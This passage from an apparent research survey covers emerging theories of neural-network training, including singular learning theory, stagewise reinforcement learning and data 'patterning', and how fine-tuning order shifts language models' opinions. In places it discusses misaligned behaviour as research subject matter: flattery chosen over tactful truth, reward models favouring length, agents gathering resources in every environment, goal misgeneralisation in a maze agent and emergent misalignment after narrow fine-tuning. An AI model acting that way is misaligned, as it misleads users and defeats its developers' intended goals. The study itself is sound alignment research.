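In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argued that laws for those ordinary networks are already emerging. They expect a "learning mechanics" that would describe training the way mechanics describes moving bodies. They start from the fact that whoever trains a network knows its architecture, data, loss and update rule, and can record every weight at every step. They think the obstacle is complexity, and that physicists have dealt with this kind of complexity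 before. Nobody tracks each molecule in a gas, but its pressure and temperature obey a simple law.

One of their five lines of evidence is a set of simple empirical laws. A large language model's loss on new text falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Another law concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss around the current weights. Under gradient descent on the full dataset with step size η, sharpness typically rises during training and then stays near 2/η. The limit is 2/η because, in a valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, that factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot further each time until they leave the steep region.

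Developers can also tune the step size on a small network and transfer the setting to a large one. The best step size usually changes with a network's width, so they used to search for it again at each size. Theorists then worked out how to rescale the starting weights and step sizes so that the best setting stays nearly constant. Theorists also study infinitely wide networks, where the mathematics is simpler, and they found two training regimes there that also appear at ordinary sizes. One experiment produced both by training a 200-unit network to imitate a three-unit one. With a small multiplier on its output, the larger network's weights moved a long way and lined up with those of the three units. With a large multiplier, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

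When the weights barely move, a linear formula describes the effect of training closely. For a squared loss and a small step, the change in the network's output on an input x is

Δf(x) = η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Here yᵢ is the right answer for training example i, and K measures how much a weight change that affects the answer to x′ also affects the answer to x. Anyone with the starting weights θ₀ can calculate K before training, so it could supply the measure of similarity between situations that shard theory lacks. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear in this sense. They also warn that linear networks miss much of what makes deep learning work, since their internal representations hardly change.

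The last evidence from Simon and colleagues concerns variation among seeds. Networks with different starting weights, sizes and even architectures often develop similar internal representations, and the similarity grows as the networks improve. In one comparison, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. These findings support the shard theorists' view that architecture matters little, and they suggest that the data determine much of what a network learns. But the degree of similarity depends on the measure, as they acknowledge, and McCoy's models also looked nearly identical until the right test revealed their differences.

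Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their programme, learning mechanics. One is that decades of work have produced no theory, and they reply that large networks became available for study only recently and that other sciences also took decades. Another is that today's theory covers only toy systems, and they reply that partial theories already help engineers, for example in transferring step sizes. A third is that people care about a model's high-level behaviour, which a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to describe. They concede much of this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside networks to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they place learning mechanics farthest from psychology.

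This concession matters more for forecasting values than the evidence does, because the successful laws predict averages such as loss. Even a perfect law for the loss on familiar text could not have predicted which of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models correctly identified who visited whom. The exponents in the scaling laws also come from fitting curves to finished runs, and no theory yet reliably predicts them from the data and architecture.

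The title's claim is also hard to refute, like any claim that something exists. But Simon and colleagues name results that would test their programme, including calculating scaling exponents before training, and expect solutions to such problems within about ten years. They also hold that a theory should make quantitative predictions, with stated limits on where it applies, and a theory of values would have to meet the same standard.

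### A network whose training can be solved

Simon and colleagues' simplest example is the linear network, which only multiplies its input by a series of tables of weights. It can learn only straight-line relationships, but its training is complicated because the layers' weights multiply each other. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked out exactly how its weights change during training, under certain conditions.

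The solution breaks the task into modes. A mode is a pattern in the data that links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, such as the link between being a bird and having feathers and wings. Its strength s measures how strongly the pattern shows up in the training data. In a two-layer network with suitable starting weights, each mode has its own pair of weights, a in the first layer and b in the second, and the network has learned an amount u = ab of it. The loss for the mode is ½(s − ab)². If the steps are very small, the weights move smoothly down its slope:

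da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, so u = a² and

du/dt = 2a · da/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s. The solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st))

where u₀ is the starting value. Half-strength comes at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s). With u₀ = 0.01, that is about 0.75 for a mode of strength 4 and 2.3 for a mode of strength 1.

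| Training time t | Share learned, s = 4 | Share learned, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 4% |
| 1.5 | over 99% | 17% |
| 2.3 | over 99% | 50% |
| 4 | over 99% | 97% |

The network learns the stronger pattern almost completely before it makes much progress on the weaker one. If an engineer stopped training at t = 1.5, the network would have learned the stronger pattern but largely lack the weaker one. The engineer could have predicted this from the strength of each pattern in the data and the size of the starting weights.

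In this example, the random seed can change which mode is learned first when the two strengths are close. Suppose each starting value can fall anywhere between 0.005 and 0.02. The stronger mode then reaches half-strength at a time between 0.66 and 0.84, and the weaker one between 1.95 and 2.65, so the seed affects the timing but the data alone determine the order. Now suppose the strengths are 1.1 and 1. Equal starts of 0.01 give half-way times of 2.13 and 2.30, a gap small enough for random starts to reverse the order easily. If the starting values vary independently and evenly on a logarithmic scale, the weaker mode reaches half-strength first in more than a quarter of runs.

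Given enough time, the linear network learns every mode, so all seeds reach the same solution by different routes. Real networks differ in this respect. Fine-tuning BERT, for example, could produce solutions that gave different answers to the same question. Researchers have solved a few special cases of networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their data, but have no general framework for them. Still, networks of many kinds tend to learn simpler patterns before complex ones, so the linear case is a reasonable guide to what to look for.

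### Forecasting the odds

Even if single runs differ, a theory can still predict how often each result occurs. For the BERT models, it would predict the share of runs that learn to use grammar, and it would be wrong if 100 new runs gave a clearly different share. A developer could use such a forecast to decide how many runs to do. For example, if one run in five gave the wanted result, ten runs would give at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The developer would then need a test that identifies the good model, and the BERT results show that the ordinary test may not be enough.

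A theory of the odds could also separate the values that the data determine from those they leave to chance. The developer could trust forecasts of the former for a single run. For the latter, it makes sense to change the data until chance matters less, as McCoy and colleagues suggested for grammar and Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels. In the linear example, this means raising one strength from 1.1 to 4. Inverse design may therefore be possible without exact prediction, provided the developer can tell which choices the data leave nearly tied.

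Rare results are the hardest to predict. If 100 training runs produce no bad model, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of runs go wrong. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs with no bad model. When a model is so expensive that a company trains it only once, the company has to estimate the odds from smaller models or from mathematics such as singular learning theory, which researchers use to try to calculate which solutions training favours.

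## A mathematical theory of the stages of training

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It describes which solution a learner favours when many settings of the weights fit the data. Researchers, several of them at the organisation Timaeus, have recently applied it to neural networks during training. They want to explain why training goes through stages, and eventually to choose data that lead a network to a particular solution. If they could do this for a language model's values, they would have the inverse design that shard theorists hope for.

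### Watching a network develop

Their wider programme is developmental interpretability, the study of how the parts of a network form and change during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) contrasts it with mechanistic interpretability, which takes apart a finished network to find out how it computes its answers. Kendiukhov compares mechanistic work to anatomy and developmental work to embryology. A developer who sees a bad tendency forming could change the training instead of having to repair the finished model.

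The best-known stage is the formation of induction heads, small mechanisms inside a transformer that copy from earlier text. If a text mentions "Mrs Pemberton" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and predicts "Pemberton". Kendiukhov describes a 2022 analysis of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues, in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, a model's predictions improved by less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) as it read further into a text. Afterward they improved by about 0.4 nats, whatever the size of the model. Induction heads formed at the same time as this change.

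Sudden changes also occur in very small models. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), a transformer with 3.6 million weights learned to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Several statistics jumped together when its output changed from random fragments to coherent words. The order of stages is fairly regular too. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes models that first learn how common each word is, then rely less on this and more on short sequences of words. When they relied most on word frequency, a regression on a few such simple features accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in their predictions.

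A forecaster could therefore predict with some confidence that a new language model will learn word frequencies before phrases. But these are stages in learning skills, and a list of observed stages does not explain why they come in that order or when the next one will start.

### Many settings of the weights, one behaviour

Classical statistics usually assumes that one setting of a model's parameters is best and that any small move away from it makes the fit worse. Neural networks break this assumption. For example, the two-weight network from the last section multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the right answer is always four times the input, the network is perfect whenever the product of a and b is 4, as with a = 2 and b = 2 or a = 1 and b = 4. Statisticians call such models singular, and Watanabe's theory applies to them.

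The theory measures a solution's complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set. Let vol(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and the local learning coefficient λ records how fast:

λ(w*) = −lim_{ε→0} log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ]

Suppose the loss depends on one weight w as w². The values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so halving ε divides the width of this range by √2, and λ is ½. Each further weight that must be set independently adds another ½, so a classical model with d weights has λ = d/2. The two-weight network has λ = ½ instead of 1 because moving along the curve of pairs whose product is 4 does not change the loss. If the loss rises only as w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is ¼.

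*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that halve the remaining gap to the best loss. Many changes to the weights of a solution with a low λ barely affect the loss, whereas a solution with a high λ works only if training sets many weights precisely.

### Accuracy against complexity

To connect λ with learning, Watanabe considers an idealised learner that follows Bayes' rule. This learner starts with a probability φ(w) for every setting of the weights. Each training example multiplies the probability of w by the probability that a network with weights w gave to the right answer. After n examples, the probability of w is proportional to

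exp(−n L(w)) φ(w)

where L(w) is the average loss on those examples.

Now take a region of weight settings around one solution, and add up these quantities over the region. Settings whose loss exceeds the solution's loss L by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because the exponential crushes them. The volume of settings that still count shrinks roughly as (1/n)^λ, by the definition of λ. The total for the region is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The free energy of the solution is minus the logarithm of this total:

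F ≈ nL + λ log n

The learner gives most of its probability to the region with the lowest free energy. As the number of examples n increases, accuracy eventually outweighs complexity, because n grows much faster than log n. With few examples, though, a simple solution can have lower free energy than a more accurate one.

For example, suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. B is more accurate at every n. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 45 log n, near n = 48,600 (with natural logarithms).

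| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 435 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,361 | A |
| 48,600 | 4,914 | 4,914 | neither |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,576 | B |

The change is sudden because the odds between the two solutions depend exponentially on the difference in their free energies. The odds favour A by more than a million to one at 47,000 examples, and B by nearly half a million to one at 50,000. For most of training, you could not tell from the learner's behaviour that it would later switch to B.

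The switching point also depends heavily on quantities that are hard to know in advance. B would take over near 60,600 examples if its λ were 60 instead of 50, and near 104,000 if its loss were 0.095 instead of 0.09. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the starting probabilities φ, which can matter when n is small.

A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent, which starts from one setting and follows the slope of the loss downward. Researchers therefore treat the Bayesian learner as a model of real training that has to be tested by experiment. One hypothesis is that every sudden change in a real training run corresponds to a switch that the Bayesian learner would also make.

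Some experimental results are consistent with the model. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained to solve regression problems given in their input. These networks first approached a solution that generalised to new problems, then converged to one that memorised the training problems. The second solution had a higher estimated λ, so the networks moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one, as the idealised learner does. The example is also a warning, because the later solution was more accurate on the training data but worse on new problems.

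Other accounts of training also predict stages. The linear network in the last section learns one pattern at a time, so its complexity also rises in steps, and the equations of gradient descent give the timing without using λ. That timing depends on the starting weights, which do not appear in nL + λ log n. A pattern of strength 4, for example, reaches half-strength at time 0.75 if it starts at 0.01 and at 1.32 if it starts at 0.0001. Experiments that vary only the size of the starting weights could show which account describes a given network better. A loss that falls in steps is by itself weak evidence for either.

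### When the same example helps and then harms

The effect of a training example should change as the learner moves between solutions. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked out how in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They measure the influence of example i on example j by whether the losses on the two rise and fall together across the weight settings to which the Bayesian learner assigns high probability. If they do, emphasizing i more in training lowers the network's loss on j.

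Suppose the learner is divided between solutions U and V, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Part of the influence then comes from the difference between the solutions:

p(1 − p) (μᵢ(U) − μᵢ(V)) (μⱼ(U) − μⱼ(V))

Here μᵢ(U) is the average loss on example i under solution U. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two solutions are equally probable and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. Influence should therefore spike as the network passes from one solution to the next, especially for examples on which the two solutions differ. Influence within U may also differ from influence within V, so an example's influence can change sign.

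Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units, trained on eight living things and 15 features. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was learning to separate animals from plants, training on the dog improved its performance on the sparrow. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog hurt its performance on the sparrow. The peaks in influence came when the network began to draw a new distinction.

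They checked these estimates by retraining the network without one example and comparing the losses, which gave a similar pattern. They also removed examples for only short periods, which did the most damage when an example's estimated influence was at its peak.

Lee and colleagues then studied the Pythia models, which are public language models with saved checkpoints. Influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern grew from about step 128 of training to about step 30,000, then fell. Other researchers had found that the induction mechanism in these models rose and declined over the same period. Learning about opening brackets at first helped the models learn about closing brackets, and vice versa, but the two began to interfere as the models learned to tell them apart. In a separate small language model, Lee and colleagues gave repeated patterns extra weight just as the induction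 mechanism started to form. Induction heads then developed much faster than when the extra weight came earlier.

The language-model results mostly reproduce stages that were already known, but the retraining experiments are good evidence that timing matters. This makes values harder to forecast, because a developer who measures at the end of training whether some examples encourage candour may misjudge the effect those examples had halfway through.

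### A mouse that learns in stages

The theory described so far concerns networks that learn from labelled examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends it to reinforcement learning, in which the system's own actions help to produce its data. The paper replaces the loss with the regret G, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the current policy's average reward. Each training example is a whole episode, and n counts episodes.

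The extension needs two extra steps. Rewards are not probabilities, so Elliott and colleagues borrow a convention from control theory in which the probability of something falls exponentially with its cost. Episodes also come from earlier versions of the system. They therefore reweight each episode by how likely the policy under consideration would be to produce it, compared with the policy that did. With these changes they prove that

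F ≈ nG + λ log n

for the best policies, and for other local optima that satisfy a further condition. If a simple policy has regret higher by δG and a λ lower by δλ, the complex policy takes over at the number of episodes n* for which

n* / log n* = δλ / δG

The proof assumes that no episode earns more reward than the best policy would earn on average from the same starting point. This holds in an environment without chance, such as a maze. It can fail in a conversation, where a chatbot may earn more than that average because the user happens to be easily pleased.

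Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simplified version of the cheese maze. The mouse moves in an 11×11 grid with no inner walls and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by a factor γ for each step it takes. With γ = 0.98, cheese reached in ten steps is worth 0.83. In a share α of training episodes, the cheese and the mouse appear in random positions, and in the rest the cheese is in the top-left corner. The maze has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret of any policy exactly. They trained a network with 15 convolutional layers using REINFORCE, the reward-multiplied update described at the start of this report.

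With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the mouse typically behaved one way for a long time, then quickly switched to another. Each change cut the regret sharply and raised λ. The table gives the average estimates for 25 separately trained networks, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
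| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

Elliott and colleagues had predicted the direction of both changes from the theory, and the results matched. But they chose these settings because both transitions occurred most often under them. With γ = 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse skipped the second stage. Within the third stage, λ also drifted slowly downwards while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The stages therefore tend to occur in this order under certain conditions, and a forecaster would need to know when a stage will be missing.

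The estimates of λ are themselves uncertain, especially for the second stage. Nobody can compute the volume in the definition directly for a large network. Researchers instead let copies of the trained network wander, adding random noise to gradient descent while a pull towards the trained weights keeps the copies nearby, and measure how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights)

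The number β controls how far the copies move from the trained network. With nβ = 1,000, as in the mouse experiments, an average rise in loss of 0.028 gives λ̂ = 28. If the pull is too weak, the copies may improve on the trained network or become generally bad. If the pull is too strong, they hardly move, and the estimate is mostly random error.

Each estimate for the mouse used five such runs of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 mazes per step, or 144 million mazes in total. That is feasible in a tiny gridworld, but it would take a great deal of compute for a large language model that acts over long episodes. Small errors in λ can also move the predicted switch a long way, as the example of solutions A and B showed.

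Elliott and colleagues also looked for a formula that gives the timing of the change from the first stage to the second. They trained 14 or 15 networks in each of twelve combinations of α and γ, and found that

steps ≈ −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1h, with h = 1/(1 − γ)

fitted with an error of at most 9.1%. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 it gives about 990 steps. The fit is impressive, but they made it after the runs had finished, and it contains neither λ nor the regret. It is a description of these networks and does not show that the free-energy formula could have supplied the date.

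One part of the fitted formula seems to conflict with the theory. Elliott and colleagues reason that a larger α gives the mouse more to gain from leaving the first stage, because the cheese is more often somewhere else. Other things being equal, a larger gain should make the change happen sooner, but in the formula each increase of 0.1 in α delays it by about 69 steps. The effect of γ is as expected. A mouse that discounts later rewards more heavily gains more from taking short paths, and it changes sooner.

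### When a simpler policy wins

The second stage is a version of the fault that Langosco and colleagues demonstrated. The mouse goes to the corner and gets the cheese only if the cheese is on the way. In one training run, a developer who stopped after about 2,000 steps would have had a mouse that ignored most displaced cheese, although the training rewarded only cheese. Elliott and colleagues argue that a developer who sees this should not assume that the current policy only needs refining. The intended policy may be an entirely different solution, and the data so far may not be enough to outweigh its extra complexity.

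In the Bayesian model, the simpler policy wins as long as

δλ > (n / log n) × δG

Suppose a chat model could learn one of two values, agreeing with its users (solution A) or telling them the truth tactfully even when it is unwelcome (solution B). The training data mildly favour B, because in a few examples agreement is the wrong answer. With the losses and complexities given earlier, a developer who stops training before about 48,600 examples gets a model that agrees with its users, even though the data specify B correctly and B scores better on them.

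The designer can make B take over sooner by widening the gap in loss between A and B. If examples of unwelcome truth were common enough to make the gap ten times as large, and the complexities stayed the same, B would take over near 3,700 examples. This may partly explain why displacing a small share of the coins was enough to change what the agent in CoinRun learned. If both values always fit the data equally well, the gap is zero and more data only strengthen the preference for the simpler one, as with a mouse whose cheese is always in the corner.

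Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this to be a general problem for alignment. Human values involve many special rules, exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that fits most of the training data will often be much simpler than the values themselves. They add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone or a robot tends to trade accuracy for simplicity, which could push the model back towards a shortcut.

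Elliott and colleagues also suggest that a reward model, the network that scores answers when developers train a chatbot on human preferences, may learn that people like longer answers or lists, because this is simpler than learning what makes an answer good. Similarly, an agent trained in many environments may learn to gather resources in all of them, because one general habit is simpler to represent than a separate plan for each. Both examples apply the formula by analogy, without measured values of λ.

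The argument depends on the intended value being the more complex one, which is not obvious for a language model. A pretrained model already represents honesty, politeness and much else that people care about, so learning to act honestly might require only a small adjustment. Lying consistently over a long conversation could be harder to learn. Researchers would need to measure whether a good value or a bad one has the lower λ, and the answer may vary with the starting model and the value.

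### Choosing data to get a chosen solution

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues proposed a research agenda for learning to "read" the structure inside networks on a sound mathematical basis and to "write" it by designing patterns in the training data, which they call patterning. In support of patterning, they point out that most alignment methods, including fine-tuning and training on human preferences, already work by changing what data the model sees. Developers do this without knowing how a change in data alters the network's internal structure, or how that structure determines its behavior in new situations.

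In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet put the second part into practice. For each training example, they estimate how a property of the network would shift if that example counted slightly more. Physicists call such a response a susceptibility, as when a magnetic field changes a material's magnetisation. If χ is the table of these responses, a small change dh in the weighting of the data shifts the properties by dμ = χ dh. To get a desired shift, they solve the equation backwards:

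dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is a generalised inverse of the table, which picks the smallest reweighting that does the job. If no reweighting of the available examples could produce the shift, the calculation shows that as well.

Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction mechanism in a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. The calculation singled out the tokens in repeated phrases, so they gave those tokens 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight and trained four networks at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With the normal weight, a network usually formed one and sometimes two. With four times the normal weight, they formed sooner, and there were often three. An engineer who knew what induction heads do might have predicted these results without the calculation.

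The second experiment is closer to the problem of values, because two rules fit the training data equally well. Transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly formed. The training data left out strings, such as "))((", that have as many opening as closing brackets but in an impossible order. A network could therefore score perfectly with either the Nested rule, which checks that the brackets match, or the Equal-Count rule, which only compares the number of each kind. Testing on the excluded strings shows which rule a network learned, because a network that uses Nested gets nearly all of them right and one that uses Equal-Count gets nearly all of them wrong.

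Both rules have zero loss on the training data, so the theory implies that the network should favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise the λ of one rule more than that of the other. For instance, if giving some string more weight would raise the λ of Equal-Count by 3 and that of Nested by 1 (invented numbers), adding more such strings should push networks towards Nested. They used 30 trained networks to find strings of this kind and of the opposite kind, wrote more of each, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

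| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings that are hard for Nested | 0.004 |
| More strings chosen to be hard for Equal-Count | 0.497 |

The two rules agree on every added string, so the added strings gave no evidence about which rule was right. On the original data, most networks learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested. When the added strings were hard for Nested, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The other dataset moved networks towards Nested, but the average rose only to about a half. A developer who wanted Nested would still get the wrong rule in a large share of runs.

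One prediction also failed. Strings that were supposed to raise the λ of Equal-Count lowered it for both rules, and lowered it more for Nested. This still favoured Nested, as predicted, but for a different reason from the one Wang and Murfet had given. They suggest that the prediction failed because the equation holds for tiny changes in the data, while theirs were large. The experiment is good evidence that the method can find examples that matter, but weaker evidence that it can calculate their effects.

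Wang and Murfet regard the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent as a hypothesis, and count their results as some support for it. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used the same responses to study networks that learn from physical systems. They identified the conditions under which a network learns most from an input feature, and confirmed these by experiment. They also tracked the emergence of abilities such as collision detection.

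Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues defend the need for a theory of this kind against people who doubt it because today's models came from trial and error. They point to the steam engine, which engineers first built by tinkering. As pressures and temperatures rose, boilers failed and people died, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. To those who think networks are too complicated to understand in the necessary depth, they reply that researchers have already found recognisable structure inside large language models, though they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

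### What the theory has predicted so far

None of these experiments predicted a language model's values. The abilities and rules involved are copying, matching brackets, spelling words and detecting collisions, and the nearest thing to a value is the mouse's preference for the corner over the cheese. For the mouse, the theory predicted that simple policies with more regret would come before complex ones with less, but it did not predict that the simple policy would be "go to the top left". Elliott and colleagues identified the stages by looking at trained mice, and they built the maze knowing that earlier agents had learned to prefer the corner.

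Nobody in these experiments used λ to calculate in advance when a transition would happen. The bracket experiment came closest to a forecast, because Wang and Murfet predicted the effect of a change in data and then trained new networks. They predicted which way the proportions would move, but didn't predict when any one network would change or how many would end up with each rule.

Some evidence suggests that a language model's conduct can also change in a stage. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Edward Turner (not shard theory's Alex Turner) and colleagues found such a change in 2025 while studying emergent misalignment, the broad bad conduct that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. Models of several families and sizes took only a narrow window of training steps to learn the internal direction that produces this conduct. The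 researchers found this by examining the runs, not by calculating it beforehand. The 2026 paper also proposes that the bad behaviour should lag behind a peak in the size of the weight updates, by a delay that grows with the logarithm of the model's capability. That would be a testable forecast of when the change happens, but the derivation is incomplete and the forecast does not predict which values the model will acquire.

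Researchers could next test the formula on the mouse. They would estimate λ for going to the corner and for going to the cheese, calculate n* for an untried mixture of mazes, and publish the prediction before training. A correct prediction would show that the formula works for one simple conflict between goals. A similar test on a language model would need two candidate behaviours, such as candour and flattery, and a reliable estimate of λ for each.

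The Bayesian model also leaves out path dependence, which shard theorists consider essential. Its learner multiplies the evidence from all the examples, so it reaches the same conclusion whatever order they come in. In Lee and colleagues' own experiments, the same examples had a larger effect when they came at the right point in training, which suggests that real networks are sensitive to order.

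## How the order and framing of training change the resulting values

Shard theorists expect the order of training to greatly affect a network's values. Language models are a good place to test this, because developers fine-tune them in separate stages and can change the order of the stages or the data used in each.

### Supervised fine-tuning does most of the work

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four models through fine-tuning: Meta's Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. At regular intervals, each model answered 50 questions on each of eleven topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and two of the researchers agreed with 92% of a sample of 100 judgements. A shift of 0.38 means that one of the three stances became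 38 percentage points more likely. The test measures opinions in open replies and doesn't force the model to choose between two values.

Supervised fine-tuning changed these opinions early, and sometimes by a lot. The smaller Llama model was trained either on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by another language model. With WildChat, its neutral replies on immigration rose by 0.38 and were close to their peak after 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, neutral replies rose by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15.

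WildChat and Alpaca both contained opinions, although neither was assembled to teach them. On the eleven topics, 72.3% of WildChat's examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals to take a position. Someone who had counted the stances in each dataset could have predicted the direction of both shifts.

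Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference training on two popular public datasets, comparing DPO with PPO and SimPO. PPO trains a separate model to score answers and penalises the language model for straying from its starting point. SimPO pushes the better answer ahead of the worse one until it leads by a fixed margin, then largely stops. For three topics on one of the datasets, the average shift in stance was about 0.09. The largest was 0.27, when SimPO made the smaller Llama model more supportive of action on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues call the shifts minimal, which is fair for most of them but not for the largest.

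They suspected the data were responsible, because in both datasets the preferred and rejected answers usually took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Training a model to prefer one over the other would therefore do little to change its opinions. To test this, they had a large model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much more likely the preferred stance became in the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

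| Algorithm | Immigration, towards support | Immigration, towards opposition | Abortion, towards support | Abortion, towards opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

DPO could therefore override the opinions set by supervised fine-tuning when the paired answers disagreed. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards, but moves the model only part of the way towards one it doesn't. The immigration figures fit this pattern weakly, and the abortion figures don't fit it at all.

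They attribute the gaps between algorithms to the formulas each one optimises. PPO's penalty for straying from the starting model does hold a model back, since weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. But DPO ran with a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so part of its advantage may come from larger steps.

### Eleven mixtures and five routes

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled exactly which opinions the training data expressed. They took questions from American opinion surveys and compared pairs of groups: Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They treated each group's most common answer as its opinion and kept only questions on which the two groups' answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left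 200 questions for the comparison of Democrats with Republicans.

Liu and colleagues used half of the questions for training, each reworded in 25 ways. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets, in which the share of answers from one group, p, ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They then trained three models of similar size (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways. All five began with SFT, which taught the models to answer with an option number. One stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Every stage before the last used an even mixture, so only the last stage pushed the model towards one group.

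The agreement score gives the share of a model's answers that match one group, leaving out answers that match neither:

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

In a made-up example, 70% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 test questions, the trained model gives the Democratic answer 84 times, the Republican answer 14 times and some other answer twice. Its agreement score is 84/98, or 0.86. The amplification score is the agreement score minus the Democratic share of the training answers, here 0.86 − 0.70 = 0.16. When that share is below one half, the order of subtraction is reversed, so a positive score always means that the model exaggerates the majority.

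The table gives the average amplification over the three models and the three pairs of groups.

| Route | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

On covered questions, all five routes exaggerated the mixture on average, and only one of the 45 combinations of route, model and groups understated it. The order of training also mattered. Models trained with both DPO and GRPO exaggerated the mixture by 0.04 if they finished with GRPO and by 0.13 if they finished with DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so sure of its answers that GRPO has little effect afterwards, because GRPO learns nothing when all the answers it compares are the same. DPO's training data supplies both answers, so DPO works as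 well after GRPO as before.

Part of the exaggeration comes from the scoring method. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 70% probability on every question would reproduce the mixture perfectly, but its most likely answer would always be Democratic, so its agreement score would be 1. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification shrank for every route, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. They warn that the ranking of the routes can change depending on which score is used.

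Models also came much closer to the mixture when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. On questions that training had not covered, opinions still moved towards the majority, but by less than the mixture would suggest. They stopped moving when p went below 0.3 or above 0.7. The exaggeration on familiar questions did not carry over to new ones for any of the five routes.

### Undoing a preference

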